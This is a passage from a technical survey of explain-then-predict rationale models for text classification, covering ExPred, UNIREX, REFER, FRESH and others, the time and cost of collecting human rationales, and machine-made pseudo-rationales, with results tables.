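The pipeline with access to the question reached a macro F1 (the F1 score for the label, averaged over the classes) of 0.417, lower than the 0.472 of a network that read the question but not the report. When Lehman and colleagues gave a network the passages that the doctors had marked, the score rose to 0.739, so finding the evidence was the main obstacle.

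DeYoung and colleagues replaced both networks with BERT models, a design they call BERT-to-BERT. On their version of the clinical data, macro F1 rose from 0.471 to 0.708, and the token F1 of the rationales rose from 0.123 to 0.468.

Both pipelines in the ERASER comparison train the predictor on human rationales, although in use it receives the passages the selector chooses. DeYoung and colleagues call this a type of teacher forcing, which means training a network on correct inputs instead of the ones an earlier step produces. The two networks can then be trained independently, but the predictor gets no training on the selector's mistakes. Suppose it has learned from passages like "is a tedious mess" and then receives "The cast is charming" from a negative review. Praise always came with a positive label in its training data, so it confidently outputs "positive". If it had been trained on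 the selector's output, its training data would have included praise of actors from negative reviews, and it could have learned to treat such praise as weak evidence.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a predictor on human rationales. It scored 0.899 on Movie Reviews, 0.921 on FEVER and 0.759 on MultiRC. BERT-to-BERT, whose predictor is trained on human rationales but tested on machine-selected ones, scored 0.860, 0.877 and 0.633. The differences of 3.9, 4.4 and 12.6 points give a rough idea of how much this mismatch could lower scores, but they overstate the effect, because the machine's selection leaves out some of the evidence and no change in training could restore it.

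Removing the mismatch did not always help. Zhang and colleagues also built a model whose selector learns only from human rationales and whose predictor trains on that selector's output. It scored 9.2 points higher than BERT-to-BERT on MultiRC, but 4.6 points lower on Movie Reviews and 8.2 points lower on FEVER. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch, because one model's selector picks words and the other's picks whole sentences.

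### ExPred: explain, predict, and predict again

In both pipelines, the selector learns nothing about the task except through the human rationales. Zhang and colleagues' main model, ExPred, trains it on the labels as well. A BERT encoder reads the full text, and two smaller networks use its output. One is an auxiliary classifier that predicts the label. The other gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. The first stage of training minimises

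loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss.

Zhang and colleagues set the weight λ to 2 for FEVER, 5 for Movie Reviews and 20 for MultiRC, which gave the best balance of macro F1 and token F1 on validation texts. Results were fairly stable for λ between 1 and 50, but label performance fell quickly above 50.

Training on both losses at once avoids a problem that Lehman and colleagues encountered. They trained a single network's attention weights first on the marked passages and then on the labels. The network's ability to identify the passages peaked at the end of the first phase and dropped sharply once training on the labels began.

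After the first stage, ExPred's selector no longer changes. In each training text, the program replaces the words the selector did not choose with full stops. It discards the texts that the auxiliary classifier got wrong, to keep first-stage errors out of the predictor's training. The predictor, a separate BERT model, then learns to predict the label from the remaining masked texts. At test time the program discards nothing and ignores the auxiliary classifier's label.

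The table gives macro F1 for the label and token F1 for the rationale. "First stage" is the auxiliary classifier, which reads the full text and has the same rationales as the final model. The results for Lei and colleagues' design and the two pipelines come from DeYoung and colleagues.

| Model | Macro F1: Movies | Macro F1: FEVER | Macro F1: MultiRC | Token F1: Movies | Token F1: FEVER | Token F1: MultiRC |
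|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, labels only | 0.920 | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.322 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lei and colleagues, with human rationales | 0.914 | 0.719 | 0.655 | 0.285 | 0.234 | 0.456 |
| Pipeline, recurrent networks | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.614 | 0.139 | 0.523 | 0.140 |
| Pipeline, BERT-to-BERT | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.633 | 0.145 | 0.812 | 0.412 |
| ExPred without label loss | 0.814 | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.142 | 0.801 | 0.609 |
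| ExPred, first stage | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.718 | 0.348 | 0.837 | 0.640 |
| ExPred | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.348 | 0.837 | 0.640 |
| Full text | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.708 | – | – | – |
| Human rationales | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

ExPred's rationales agree with human ones better than those of any earlier model in the table. It also predicts labels much better than Lei and colleagues' design on FEVER and MultiRC, although on FEVER that design used older word vectors instead of BERT. However, ExPred needs a lot of annotation. It trains on human rationales for 1,600 reviews, about 98,000 claims and 24,000 reading comprehension items.

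### What the restriction costs in accuracy

On Movie Reviews, ExPred scores 0.915 and the full-text classifier 0.894, a difference of only about four reviews in a test set of 200. The full-text classifier is also weaker than it could be, because Zhang and colleagues limit the input to 512 tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks), while the average review has 774. DeYoung and colleagues avoided the limit by passing long reviews through BERT in pieces, and their full-text classifier scored 0.970, which is 5.5 points higher than ExPred.

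FEVER and MultiRC have far larger test sets and mostly shorter texts. On FEVER, ExPred scores 2.2 points below the full-text classifier and 1.3 below its own first stage. On MultiRC, the gaps are 1.0 and 2.0 points. The first stage already highlights the same words, so a developer who only wants plausible highlights could stop there and get more accurate labels. The second stage guarantees that unselected words don't reach the predictor, but this reduces accuracy on these two datasets.

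Given human rationales instead of the full text, a classifier scores 0.759 on MultiRC, 5.1 points above the full-text classifier, so a shorter input is not harmful in itself. Annotators can't have caused this gain by revealing the label through their choice of passages, because MultiRC's marked sentences belong to the question and stay the same whether a candidate answer is true or false. The loss therefore comes largely from the selector's errors. ExPred found 70 percent of the words that people had marked in MultiRC, and 37 percent of the words it selected were unmarked.

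Token F1 is a poor guide on Movie Reviews because it depends heavily on how many words a model selects. The human rationales in the test set average 241 words, nearly a third of a typical review, while ExPred selects 86. A selector that kept every word would score about 0.47, more than any model in the table. Lei and colleagues' design selected 431 words per review when trained on labels only. When human rationales were added to its objective, it selected nine, and its token F1 fell. The added supervision raised token F1 from zero to 0.234 on FEVER and 0.456 on MultiRC, where label-only training had failed to produce usable rationales.

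### Whether a selector that knows the label gives it away

ExPred's selector shares an encoder with a classifier, so the vectors it uses to choose words already contain a prediction of the label. Critics of explain-then-predict models fear that the selector can pass the label on through its choice of words, and sharing an encoder could make this easier.

Even without this shared encoder, a selector needs some information about the label to imitate human rationales. In a mixed review, an annotator marks "charming" if the verdict is positive and "tedious mess" if it is negative, so the selector has to predict the verdict before it can make the same choice. The selection of "charming" then gives the predictor more evidence of a positive verdict than the word alone would, because the selector doesn't pick that word in negative reviews. This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, and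 it would occur even if the selector imitated people perfectly.

ExPred's training removes the feedback that can teach a selector to signal "positive" by choosing a full stop. The selector is fixed before the predictor starts to learn, so no gradient rewards it for choosing words that give the label away. The rationale loss also penalises selecting words that people wouldn't mark. But the predictor can still learn any pattern that the finished selector produces. Discarding the texts that the auxiliary classifier got wrong may strengthen such a pattern, because any trace of the classifier's prediction in the remaining masks matches the correct label.

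The available evidence is indirect and comes from comparing ExPred with and without its label loss. On FEVER, adding the label loss raised macro F1 by 9.9 points, while token F1 rose only from 0.801 to 0.837. A selector that passed on the label could produce this result. However, BERT-to-BERT, whose selector never trained on labels, scored 0.877 on FEVER with a token F1 of 0.812, so ExPred without the label loss may just have been unusually weak there. On MultiRC, adding the label loss lowered macro F1 by 2.7 points, the opposite of what a leak should do. On Movie Reviews, both scores rose sharply, so better rationales could explain the gain.

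Jacovi and Goldberg's test would be more direct. It measures how well a model's decisions can be predicted from its masks alone. Running it on selectors trained with and without the label loss would show whether that loss makes the decisions easier to predict from the masks.

### Supervised selectors with a full-text classifier

Some later designs also train a selector on human rationales but let the classifier read the full text. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, replace the hard restriction with extra terms in the training objective:

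loss = L(full text) + αₛ × sufficiency loss + α꜀ × comprehensiveness loss + αₚ × rationale loss.

Here L is the usual loss for the label, and the α's are weights that the researcher sets. The two middle terms are

sufficiency loss = max(−m, L(rationale) − L(full text)) + m,

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, L(full text) − L(text without rationale)) + m.

With a margin m of 1 and label losses of 0.2 on the full text, 0.5 on the rationale and 0.9 on the remaining words, the sufficiency loss is 1.3 and the comprehensiveness loss is 0.3. Training can lower them by making the classifier more accurate on the rationale alone and less accurate without it. The comprehensiveness loss reaches zero once the label loss on the remaining words exceeds the label loss on the full text by m, so making the classifier even worse on the remaining words doesn't reduce it further.

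These terms encourage the classifier to rely on the selected words but don't guarantee that it will. On SST, UNIREX had an average sufficiency of 0.167 and an average comprehensiveness of 0.319, while an ordinary classifier with a gradient-based explanation had 0.258 and 0.119. The UNIREX rationales are more faithful by these measures, but other words still influence the label.

Chan and colleagues compared UNIREX with two explain-then-predict designs, FRESH and A2R, to which they had added training on human rationales. A2R comes from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* and uses a second predictor, which sees the full text, to help train the main one. The comparison includes SST, e-SNLI and CoS-E, which are not in the ExPred table. CoS-E contains common-sense questions with five possible answers. The figures are percentages, measuring accuracy for SST and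 CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, full text | FRESH with human rationales | A2R with human rationales | UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 93.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 95.3 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 94.3 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 62.5 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 90.5 |

Even with human rationales, the two restricted designs do about as well as guessing on CoS-E. Poor selection can't be the whole reason, since A2R's token F1 on MultiRC was 76.2, almost the same as UNIREX's 77.6. The test is also harsh, because Chan and colleagues average their results over five rationale lengths, from 1 to 50 percent of the text, and 1 percent of a CoS-E question is less than one word. ExPred, which chooses its own rationale length and trains its predictor separately, came within about a point of a full-text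 classifier on MultiRC. The accuracy loss under rationale supervision therefore depends heavily on rationale length and on how the predictor is trained.

Human-like rationales can also mislead people when the predictor is wrong. Chan and colleagues showed five people 50 sentences from SST with each model's rationale highlighted and asked which label the model had given. They guessed correctly 84 percent of the time for UNIREX and 41 percent for A2R. Without highlights, they identified the true sentiment 92 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues attribute the low A2R figure to the model often giving the wrong label alongside a human-like rationale, but this can't fully account for it, since A2R was right on 81 percent of SST overall.

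*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses the same kinds of loss but also trains the selector on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness terms. In UNIREX, these terms can't train the part of the selector that scores the words, because picking the top-scoring words is a discrete choice with no useful gradient. REFER estimates a gradient by picking the top words twice, once from the current scores and once from scores adjusted according to the gradient of the loss, and comparing the two selections. REFER doesn't provide the exclusion guarantee either, because its label loss uses the full text, although the paper's introduction describes a model that predicts from the selected words.

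On e-SNLI, adding the explanation losses raised REFER's token F1 from 0.254 to 0.792 and left macro F1 almost unchanged, at 90.4 against 90.5 percent. The classifier did not become more robust on unfamiliar data. Its accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, fell from 67.1 to 66.1 percent. The highlights also stay fairly human-like when the predicted label is wrong. In a separate breakdown, token F1 was 0.80 for correct predictions and 0.70 for incorrect ones, while sufficiency was 0.05 for correct predictions and a worse 0.16 for incorrect ones.

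### How many rationales these designs need

UNIREX can learn to produce human-like rationales from few examples. Chan and colleagues varied the share of SST training texts with human rationales from 100 percent down to 0.5 percent. As the share fell, the selector's score for ranking marked words above unmarked ones declined only slowly, and it was still high at 0.5 percent. UNIREX draws half of each training batch from the annotated texts, so it reuses the same few rationales many times.

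Ghasemi Madani and Minervini found that REFER needed more annotation. Its agreement with human rationales changed little as the annotated share rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, and came close to the full-annotation result only at 50 percent. Label performance fell as they added rationales. The two experiments use different models and training procedures, so neither establishes a general minimum. Both measure only the annotation needed to train a selector that accompanies a full-text classifier. A predictor that receives only the rationale depends more on the selector, because it can't recover evidence the selector misses.

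More recent work applies the same word-by-word training to larger models. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, detect moral themes such as care and loyalty with CHARM, a system built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its human rationales come from a collection of just 3,245 tweets, while other datasets supply labels only. The selector trains with cross-entropy on each word and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring probabilities. The system then computes

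attention = (1 − α) × the model's own attention + α × attention based on the rationale,

where it learns α during training. A higher α gives the selected words more influence, but the classifier combines vectors that the language model has already computed from the whole text.

Removing rationale supervision cut CHARM's token F1 from 0.63 to 0.12 and worsened sufficiency from 0.02 to 0.20. It also lowered label F1 on most datasets, for example from 0.72 to 0.68 on a large collection of tweets and from 0.69 to 0.65 on Reddit comments. Label F1 did not change on news articles or on a set of everyday social norms.

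Even when rationales improve label performance, annotators' time may be better spent labeling more documents. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and Herrmannova (2025) trained models to identify where in the body a cancer had started. They added 99,125 human rationales as extra training examples to 128,649 pathology reports. Models trained on additional reports instead of rationales consistently performed better.

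## What human rationales cost and what they buy

A standard classifier learns from one label per text. A selector trained on human rationales also needs a target for every word, which comes to 774 zeros and ones for the average film review in ERASER. Annotators produce these targets by reading the text and highlighting a few phrases, so they don't make 774 separate decisions. *FR* describes human rationales as expensive. Their extra cost depends mainly on how thoroughly annotators search the text and on whether labeling already required someone to read it.

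### How annotators mark a text

Zaidan and colleagues had annotators use an editor to bold the important phrases in each film review. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 phrases per review. Each bold word counts as a 1 and every other word as a 0. Most of the 0s therefore take no extra work, but they are less reliable than the 1s, because a 0 may mean that the word is not evidence or only that the annotator had stopped looking.

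Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark only enough evidence to be convincing. They could skim plot summaries, and if they went back over a paragraph to find more evidence, they were probably doing too much work. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence instead, the number of marked passages in the film reviews rose from 7.6 to 11.8 per review, and their average length rose from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens. In the clinical trial reports, the number of marked passages rose from 1.3 to 5.0 per question, and the marked share of the text rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent.

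This difference changes what a selector learns. Suppose a review calls a film "a tedious mess" and later "a waste of an evening", and the annotator marks only the first phrase. The training loss then penalises the selector for choosing "waste", although the word is good evidence. If annotators mark each piece of evidence at random about half the time, a well-trained selector will give every such word a probability of about 0.5, which is right on the border between keeping and dropping it.

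Instructions vary in other ways too. A table of rationale datasets compiled at Utrecht University includes one project that asked for "ALL" the words indicating a reviewer's sentiment, one that asked for short but sufficient rationales, and one that set the number of words to pick. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared different instructions on the same texts. Some crowd workers were asked to mark important "words" and others important "parts", and some saw sample annotations encouraging them to highlight complete phrases. The workers' selections changed with the instructions, so two datasets can have different rationales even if their annotators understood the texts in the same way.

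*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) points out that most annotation projects supply the correct label and ask annotators for the words that justify it. This saves annotators a decision, but people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice. In that study, annotators chose the label themselves and could call a sentence neutral, so they didn't have to find evidence for a sentiment they didn't see.

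### How long it takes

To measure the extra time, Zaidan and colleagues split 150 film reviews into three sets of fifty, one for each task: choosing the label, marking rationales for a given label, and doing both. Two paid students, A1 and A2, used the same tools and detailed guidelines. Two of the researchers, AX and AY, had already done the tasks in a less controlled pilot study. The table gives average minutes per kilobyte of text, which corrects for differences in review length.

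| Annotator | Label only | Rationales for a given label | Label and rationales | Both tasks relative to label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.252 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 1.6 times |
| A2 | 0.112 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 4.5 times |
| AX | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.288 | 1.9 times |
| AY | 0.422 | 0.626 | 1.01 | 2.4 times |

Three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long when they also marked rationales. A2 took 4.5 times as long because A2 was the fastest at labelling alone and marked ten phrases per review, twice as many as A1. A2 spent less time on each phrase, about 12 seconds compared with about 20 for A1.

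A1 took 1.04 minutes to label a review, so 1,000 labels would take about 17 hours. Marking rationales as well multiplies the time by 0.399/0.252, or 1.58, bringing it to about 27 hours. In the ten extra hours, A1 could label about 580 more reviews without rationales.

| Annotator | 1,000 labels | 1,000 labels with rationales | Reviews that the extra time would have labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 17 hours | 27 hours | 580 |
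| A2 | 8 hours | 35 hours | 3,500 |
| AX | 10 hours | 20 hours | 920 |
| AY | 29 hours | 69 hours | 1,390 |

With four people and fifty reviews per task, the averages are rough. But they vary too much for a developer to plan a budget by assuming that rationales double the time. Asking A2 to stop after five phrases would probably have saved more time than any improvement to the editor.

Zaidan and colleagues expected the overhead of marking rationales to be smaller for many other tasks. A film review gets one of two labels, yet an annotator may mark eight or nine phrases to support it. In finding names or relations in a sentence, each decision takes more thought and there are fewer words to mark as support.

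Marking rationales during labelling takes much less time than adding them afterwards. A1 took almost as long to mark rationales on reviews that already had labels as to label reviews and mark rationales together, because both require reading the review. Adding rationales to 1,000 labelled reviews would therefore take A1 about 27 hours, whereas marking them during labelling would add about ten.

Many datasets are in this position because their labels were free. The ratings in the BeerAdvocate data, for example, came from the people who wrote the reviews. The average beer review has 145 words, or roughly 0.8 kilobytes. At A1's rate, marking rationales for the 80,000 reviews that Lei and colleagues used for a single aspect would take about 420 hours. Label-only training avoids this work, although someone still has to annotate the test reviews.

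### Crowd workers and specialists

Experienced crowd workers can support a label with an excerpt in hardly any extra time. For *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Some gave only a judgement, while others also pasted in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Workers who completed at least twenty tasks averaged 27 seconds without an excerpt and 29 seconds with one.

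Two seconds is too low an estimate for training a selector. The workers needed only one convincing excerpt, so the rest of the page may contain evidence just as good. The experienced group did about half the work but made up only 8 percent of the workers. Even they were slow at first, and they took longer to speed up when they had to provide an excerpt. Both tasks paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have driven away people who found excerpts slow to provide.

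Several other studies of sentiment and topic classification report that highlighting at most doubled the annotation time. *ER-Test* (2022) reports a similar result for 200 sentences from film reviews, each annotated by three Mechanical Turk workers. Labels took 141 seconds per sentence, rationales for a given label took 110, and both together took 263. Unlike Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, these workers saved no time by doing both jobs at once. This is plausible because reading a single sentence once instead of twice saves little time.

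Costs rise when annotators have to find all the evidence or know the subject. DeYoung and colleagues paid fluent English speakers $8.50 an hour to mark all the evidence in film reviews, which took about five minutes per review. For the clinical trial reports they hired medical professionals, who took 31 minutes per report at an average cost of $13. At these rates, 1,000 film reviews would take 83 hours and cost about $710, and 1,000 trial reports would take 517 hours and cost $13,000. The reports took longer because they are about six times as long as the reviews, and the medical professionals' hourly pay was about three times as high.

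The cost of collecting human rationales is easy to underestimate. For a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, DeYoung and colleagues offered crowd workers $1.50 per document. Each document took 21 minutes on average, so the pay came to about $4.30 an hour, much less than the researchers had intended.

Rationales from specialists are correspondingly scarce in some fields. In the Utrecht table, one collection marked by legal experts covers 50 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and another covers 56 from the Indian Supreme Court. Annotators without legal training would be cheaper, but they may choose different passages. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) raises this possibility for its own data on forced labour, whose annotators were not legal scholars.

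A new question usually requires new rationales. *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification* (Wang, Sharma and Bilgic, 2022) gives the example of lawyers who sort documents by their relevance to a case. The next case needs new labels, and the passages that made a document relevant to the old case may be irrelevant to the new one. Similarly, the words that explain a beer's smell rating don't help explain its palate rating.

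### People agree more on the label than on the reasons

Checking the quality of rationales adds to the cost, because annotators often mark different words. In the timing study, any two annotators agreed on the labels of 92 to 97 percent of the reviews. They agreed much less on the rationales, even though Zaidan and colleagues counted any overlap between two phrases as a match. A2 matched 70 percent of the phrases that A1 marked, but A1 matched only 42 percent of A2's.

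Most of this disagreement comes from differences in how thorough the annotators were. Between 76 and 91 percent of each annotator's marked phrases overlapped with a phrase from at least one of the other three, so few choices were unusual. Occasionally, annotators read the same words in opposite ways. For example, AX marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, while AY marked part of it as a reason for judging the review negative.

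Having several people mark each text makes the result depend less on one person's habits, but three annotators working at A1's speed would need 82 hours for 1,000 reviews. Researchers must then decide how to combine the marks. If one person marks "is a tedious mess", another "tedious mess" and a third only "tedious", the union of their choices has four words and the intersection has one. Kamp and colleagues created both versions of HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, so the same annotations produced two different sets of training targets.

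### What rationales add to accuracy

If the goal is accuracy, rationales are worth collecting only if they improve it more than labelling additional texts in the same time would. Zaidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,600 labelled film reviews, and it reached 88.5 percent accuracy without rationales and 92.2 percent with rationales for every review. With rationales for only half the reviews, it reached 91.7 percent, so the first 800 sets provided most of the benefit.

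In the study, training on 800 reviews with rationales gave slightly higher accuracy than training on 1,600 with labels alone. The next table combines these accuracies with each annotator's speed to compare the two approaches by annotation time.

| Training data | Accuracy | A1 | A2 | AX | AY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 reviews, labels only | 88.5% | 28 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours | 46 hours |
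| 800 reviews, all with rationales | 89.3% | 22 hours | 28 hours | 16 hours | 55 hours |
| 800 reviews, half with rationales | 89.2% | 18 hours | 17 hours | 12 hours | 39 hours |

Marking half of the reviews saves time for everyone except A2, who would do better to label more reviews. The hours are estimates because the accuracies come from a classifier trained on one researcher's rationales. A better model can also make a larger difference than rationales. DeYoung and colleagues' full-text BERT classifier later scored 0.970 on Movie Reviews without rationales.

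Wang and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from Sharma and Bilgic (2018), who found that one document with rationales can be worth as many as 20 with labels alone. In one of the most favourable cases, a simple classifier that separated texts about cars from texts about aviation needed 656 labelled documents to reach a target score, but only 29 with rationales. However, the annotator in these experiments was a computer program that marked one word per document from a list of 67 words that had a strong statistical association with the right class. A person can't consult such a list, and making one requires many labelled documents. Human highlights also helped Sharma and Bilgic's classifier, but it worked better when it gave them less weight, because people often highlight whole phrases or sentences.

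Wang and colleagues used human rationales to train BERT to be more confident in the correct label when given the whole review than when the sentences containing rationales were missing. The model reached 80 percent accuracy with 23 marked reviews, while an ordinary BERT classifier needed 73 labelled ones. If marking doubles the time per review, the 23 reviews take as long as 46 labels, well under the 73 that ordinary BERT needed. At A2's ratio, they would take as long as 104 labels, which is more than ordinary BERT needed. Both models also relied on 600 further labelled reviews to choose their settings, so neither could have been built from a few dozen reviews alone.

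*ER-Test* compared labels and rationales for equal amounts of annotation time. The researchers started with a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled sentences from film reviews. They estimated how many new labelled sentences, or rationales for the existing ones, annotators could add in a given time. To use the rationales, they trained the classifier to give more importance to the highlighted words. On average, 30 minutes of marking rationales improved the classifier about as much as 24 hours of labelling. With 48 hours, labelling improved it more. A few rationales can evidently correct a classifier that relies on the wrong words, but after that it benefits more from new sentences.

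The benefit appeared mainly on kinds of text that differed from the training data. In a larger experiment with rationales for every training sentence, accuracy on similar sentences stayed at about 94 percent. On long film reviews, it rose from 89.8 to 95.5 percent. But a general list of positive and negative words, which required no new annotation, raised it to 95.8 percent. For sentiment at least, a developer should try such a list before paying people to highlight words.

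A written explanation can replace even more labels than a highlight can. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) collected 30 short explanations for each of three tasks. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a news article implies that two people are married. A typical explanation was that the phrase "her husband" appears within three words of the second person's name. A program turned the explanations into rules, discarded any rules that contradicted the annotator's own example, and used the rest to label thousands of new sentences.

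A classifier trained on these sentences reached an F1 score of 50.1 out of 100 on the marriage task, compared with 41.8 for one trained on 3,000 labels. On a task about proteins, training on the 30 explanations worked only about as well as training on 150 labels. Hancock and colleagues also used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples per task to tune the classifiers, so the total annotation was larger than these comparisons suggest. Their figures don't apply to highlights, because a rule can refer to the distance between two words or to a missing word, which a highlight can't. For the same reason, a written explanation doesn't directly provide the word-by-word targets that a selector needs.

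### More rationales or more reports

The strongest evidence against paying for rationales is the cancer study by Metzner and colleagues, in which additional reports helped more than rationales did. They started with 87,252 training reports, each labelled with one of 69 cancer sites, and added either 96,679 human rationales or the same number of new labelled reports. They tested a basic model and one with an added mechanism for focusing on phrases. Macro F1 gives rare cancer sites the same weight as common ones.

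| Training data | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| With 96,679 rationales added | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| With 96,679 reports added | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Rationales raised the basic model's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for new reports. The extended model made better use of the rationales, which improved its macro F1 by about 70 percent of the amount that new reports did.

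Marking a rationale doesn't take the same amount of work as labelling a report. The average rationale has 14 words, and the average report has nearly 600. The specialists marked rationales while checking diagnoses suggested by a computer, and only when they disagreed with its first suggestion. They had already read the report by then, so highlighting a phrase probably took less time than labelling a new report would have. Metzner and colleagues didn't measure how long either task took, so we can't tell from the study which is the better use of specialists' time.

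The experiment also does not test explain-then-predict models directly. Metzner and colleagues treated each rationale as a separate short training text with the same diagnosis as its report. Their models had no selector and read the whole report to make a prediction. In preliminary tests, the researchers also used the rationales as word-by-word targets or to guide the model's attention, but both methods worked less well than adding them as training texts. These methods are closer to how a selector learns, but the researchers still measured the accuracy of the diagnosis, not the quality of the selected words.

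### What a selector gains

In all of these accuracy studies, the classifier can read the full text, not just the rationale. With enough labels, such a classifier can learn which words matter without human rationales, so the rationales are only an additional hint. An explain-then-predict model depends on them more.

The benefit varies with the task. In the ERASER comparison, human rationales helped Lei and colleagues' design find evidence on FEVER and MultiRC, where training on labels alone had failed, but not on Movie Reviews. A developer who only wants accurate predictions may therefore be right to spend the whole budget on labelling, but one who needs readable rationales may find that more labels don't help.

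Collecting rationales can also improve the labels. In Kutlu and colleagues' study, individual workers judged relevance correctly 65 percent of the time without providing an excerpt and 80 percent of the time with one. The majority vote of three workers who had to provide excerpts was correct nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for five workers who did not. Since every judgement cost five cents, the better labels cost 15 cents per page instead of 25. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to find an excerpt makes people think more carefully and makes careless answers easier to detect. The saving is largest for tasks that crowd workers often get wrong. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators already labelled over 90 percent of the reviews correctly, so they had less room to improve.

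### When rationales are expensive

Human rationales are expensive for a large training set with free labels, because people have to read every text just to mark it. Even when annotators already read the texts to label them, marking rationales takes extra time. ExPred was trained on rationales for about 98,000 FEVER claims. One extra minute per claim would come to more than 1,600 hours, which makes it tempting to have a language model mark the words instead. Long documents that only specialists understand are expensive to mark even in small numbers, especially if the next project needs rationales for a different question.

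The extra time is modest when people have to read and label the texts anyway, the texts are easy to understand, and a few convincing phrases are enough. For 1,000 film reviews, A1 and AX would each need about ten more hours. A test set costs little even if annotators mark all the evidence. At DeYoung and colleagues' rates, having two people annotate 200 film reviews takes about 33 hours in total and costs around $280. For ordinary texts like these, a developer can usually afford to check a selector against human rationales, even if annotating the whole training set would be too expensive.

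## Replacing human rationales with machine-made ones

The predictor receives only the rationale, so it cannot use unselected words, whether people or machines made the masks used to train the selector. Developers can therefore train the selector on pseudo-rationales, which are rationales made by a machine, without weakening that guarantee. The masks can come from an ordinary classifier, a model trained on a few hundred human rationales, or a large language model. These sources differ in how much human work they need and how often they select poor evidence.

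### Word scores from an ordinary classifier

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), a method that needs only class labels. FRESH first trains a BERT classifier on full texts, but uses this classifier only to score words. The score can be a gradient or the attention weight that each word receives in the second-to-last layer when BERT gathers information for the label.

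The program then turns the scores into a mask of fixed length. Suppose that in the review "The cast is charming but the film is a tedious mess", "charming" scores 0.22, "tedious" 0.20, "mess" 0.15 and every other word less than 0.05. If the rationale may contain two words, choosing the highest-scoring words gives "charming" and "tedious", one positive and one negative. Choosing the two consecutive words with the highest total score gives "tedious mess".

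Finally, a second BERT classifier, the predictor, learns to predict the labels from the selected words alone. To select words in new texts, the program can score them with the first classifier again or use a separate selector trained to reproduce the pseudo-rationales word by word. Jain and colleagues found that training a separate selector didn't improve results, so the first classifier can serve as the selector.

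### Why unfaithful scores are good enough

The scores may not reflect which words the first classifier relied on. By the second-to-last layer, BERT's vector for "mess" already contains information from the other words, so a high attention weight doesn't show that "mess" itself mattered. If the first classifier relied on "but", for example, "tedious mess" would be a false explanation of its label.

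But FRESH discards that label. The predictor receives only "tedious mess", so it cannot have used "but". Bad scores can lead to a poor selection and lower accuracy, but the predictor still receives only the selected words.

The rationale therefore explains the second classifier, not the first. A company that already uses an ordinary classifier cannot use FRESH to explain that classifier's past decisions, because the new predictor may label the same texts differently. FRESH also doesn't show why the first stage selected these words, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The first classifier's prediction can influence the scores, which may be why FRESH's masks revealed a little about the label in Jacovi and Goldberg's test.

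### Accuracy and stability

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a full-text classifier and with a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' jointly trained design. The table gives average macro F1 over five random seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. All the rationales consist of the top-scoring words. The Evidence Inference texts are abstracts of clinical trial reports.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
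|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
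| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |

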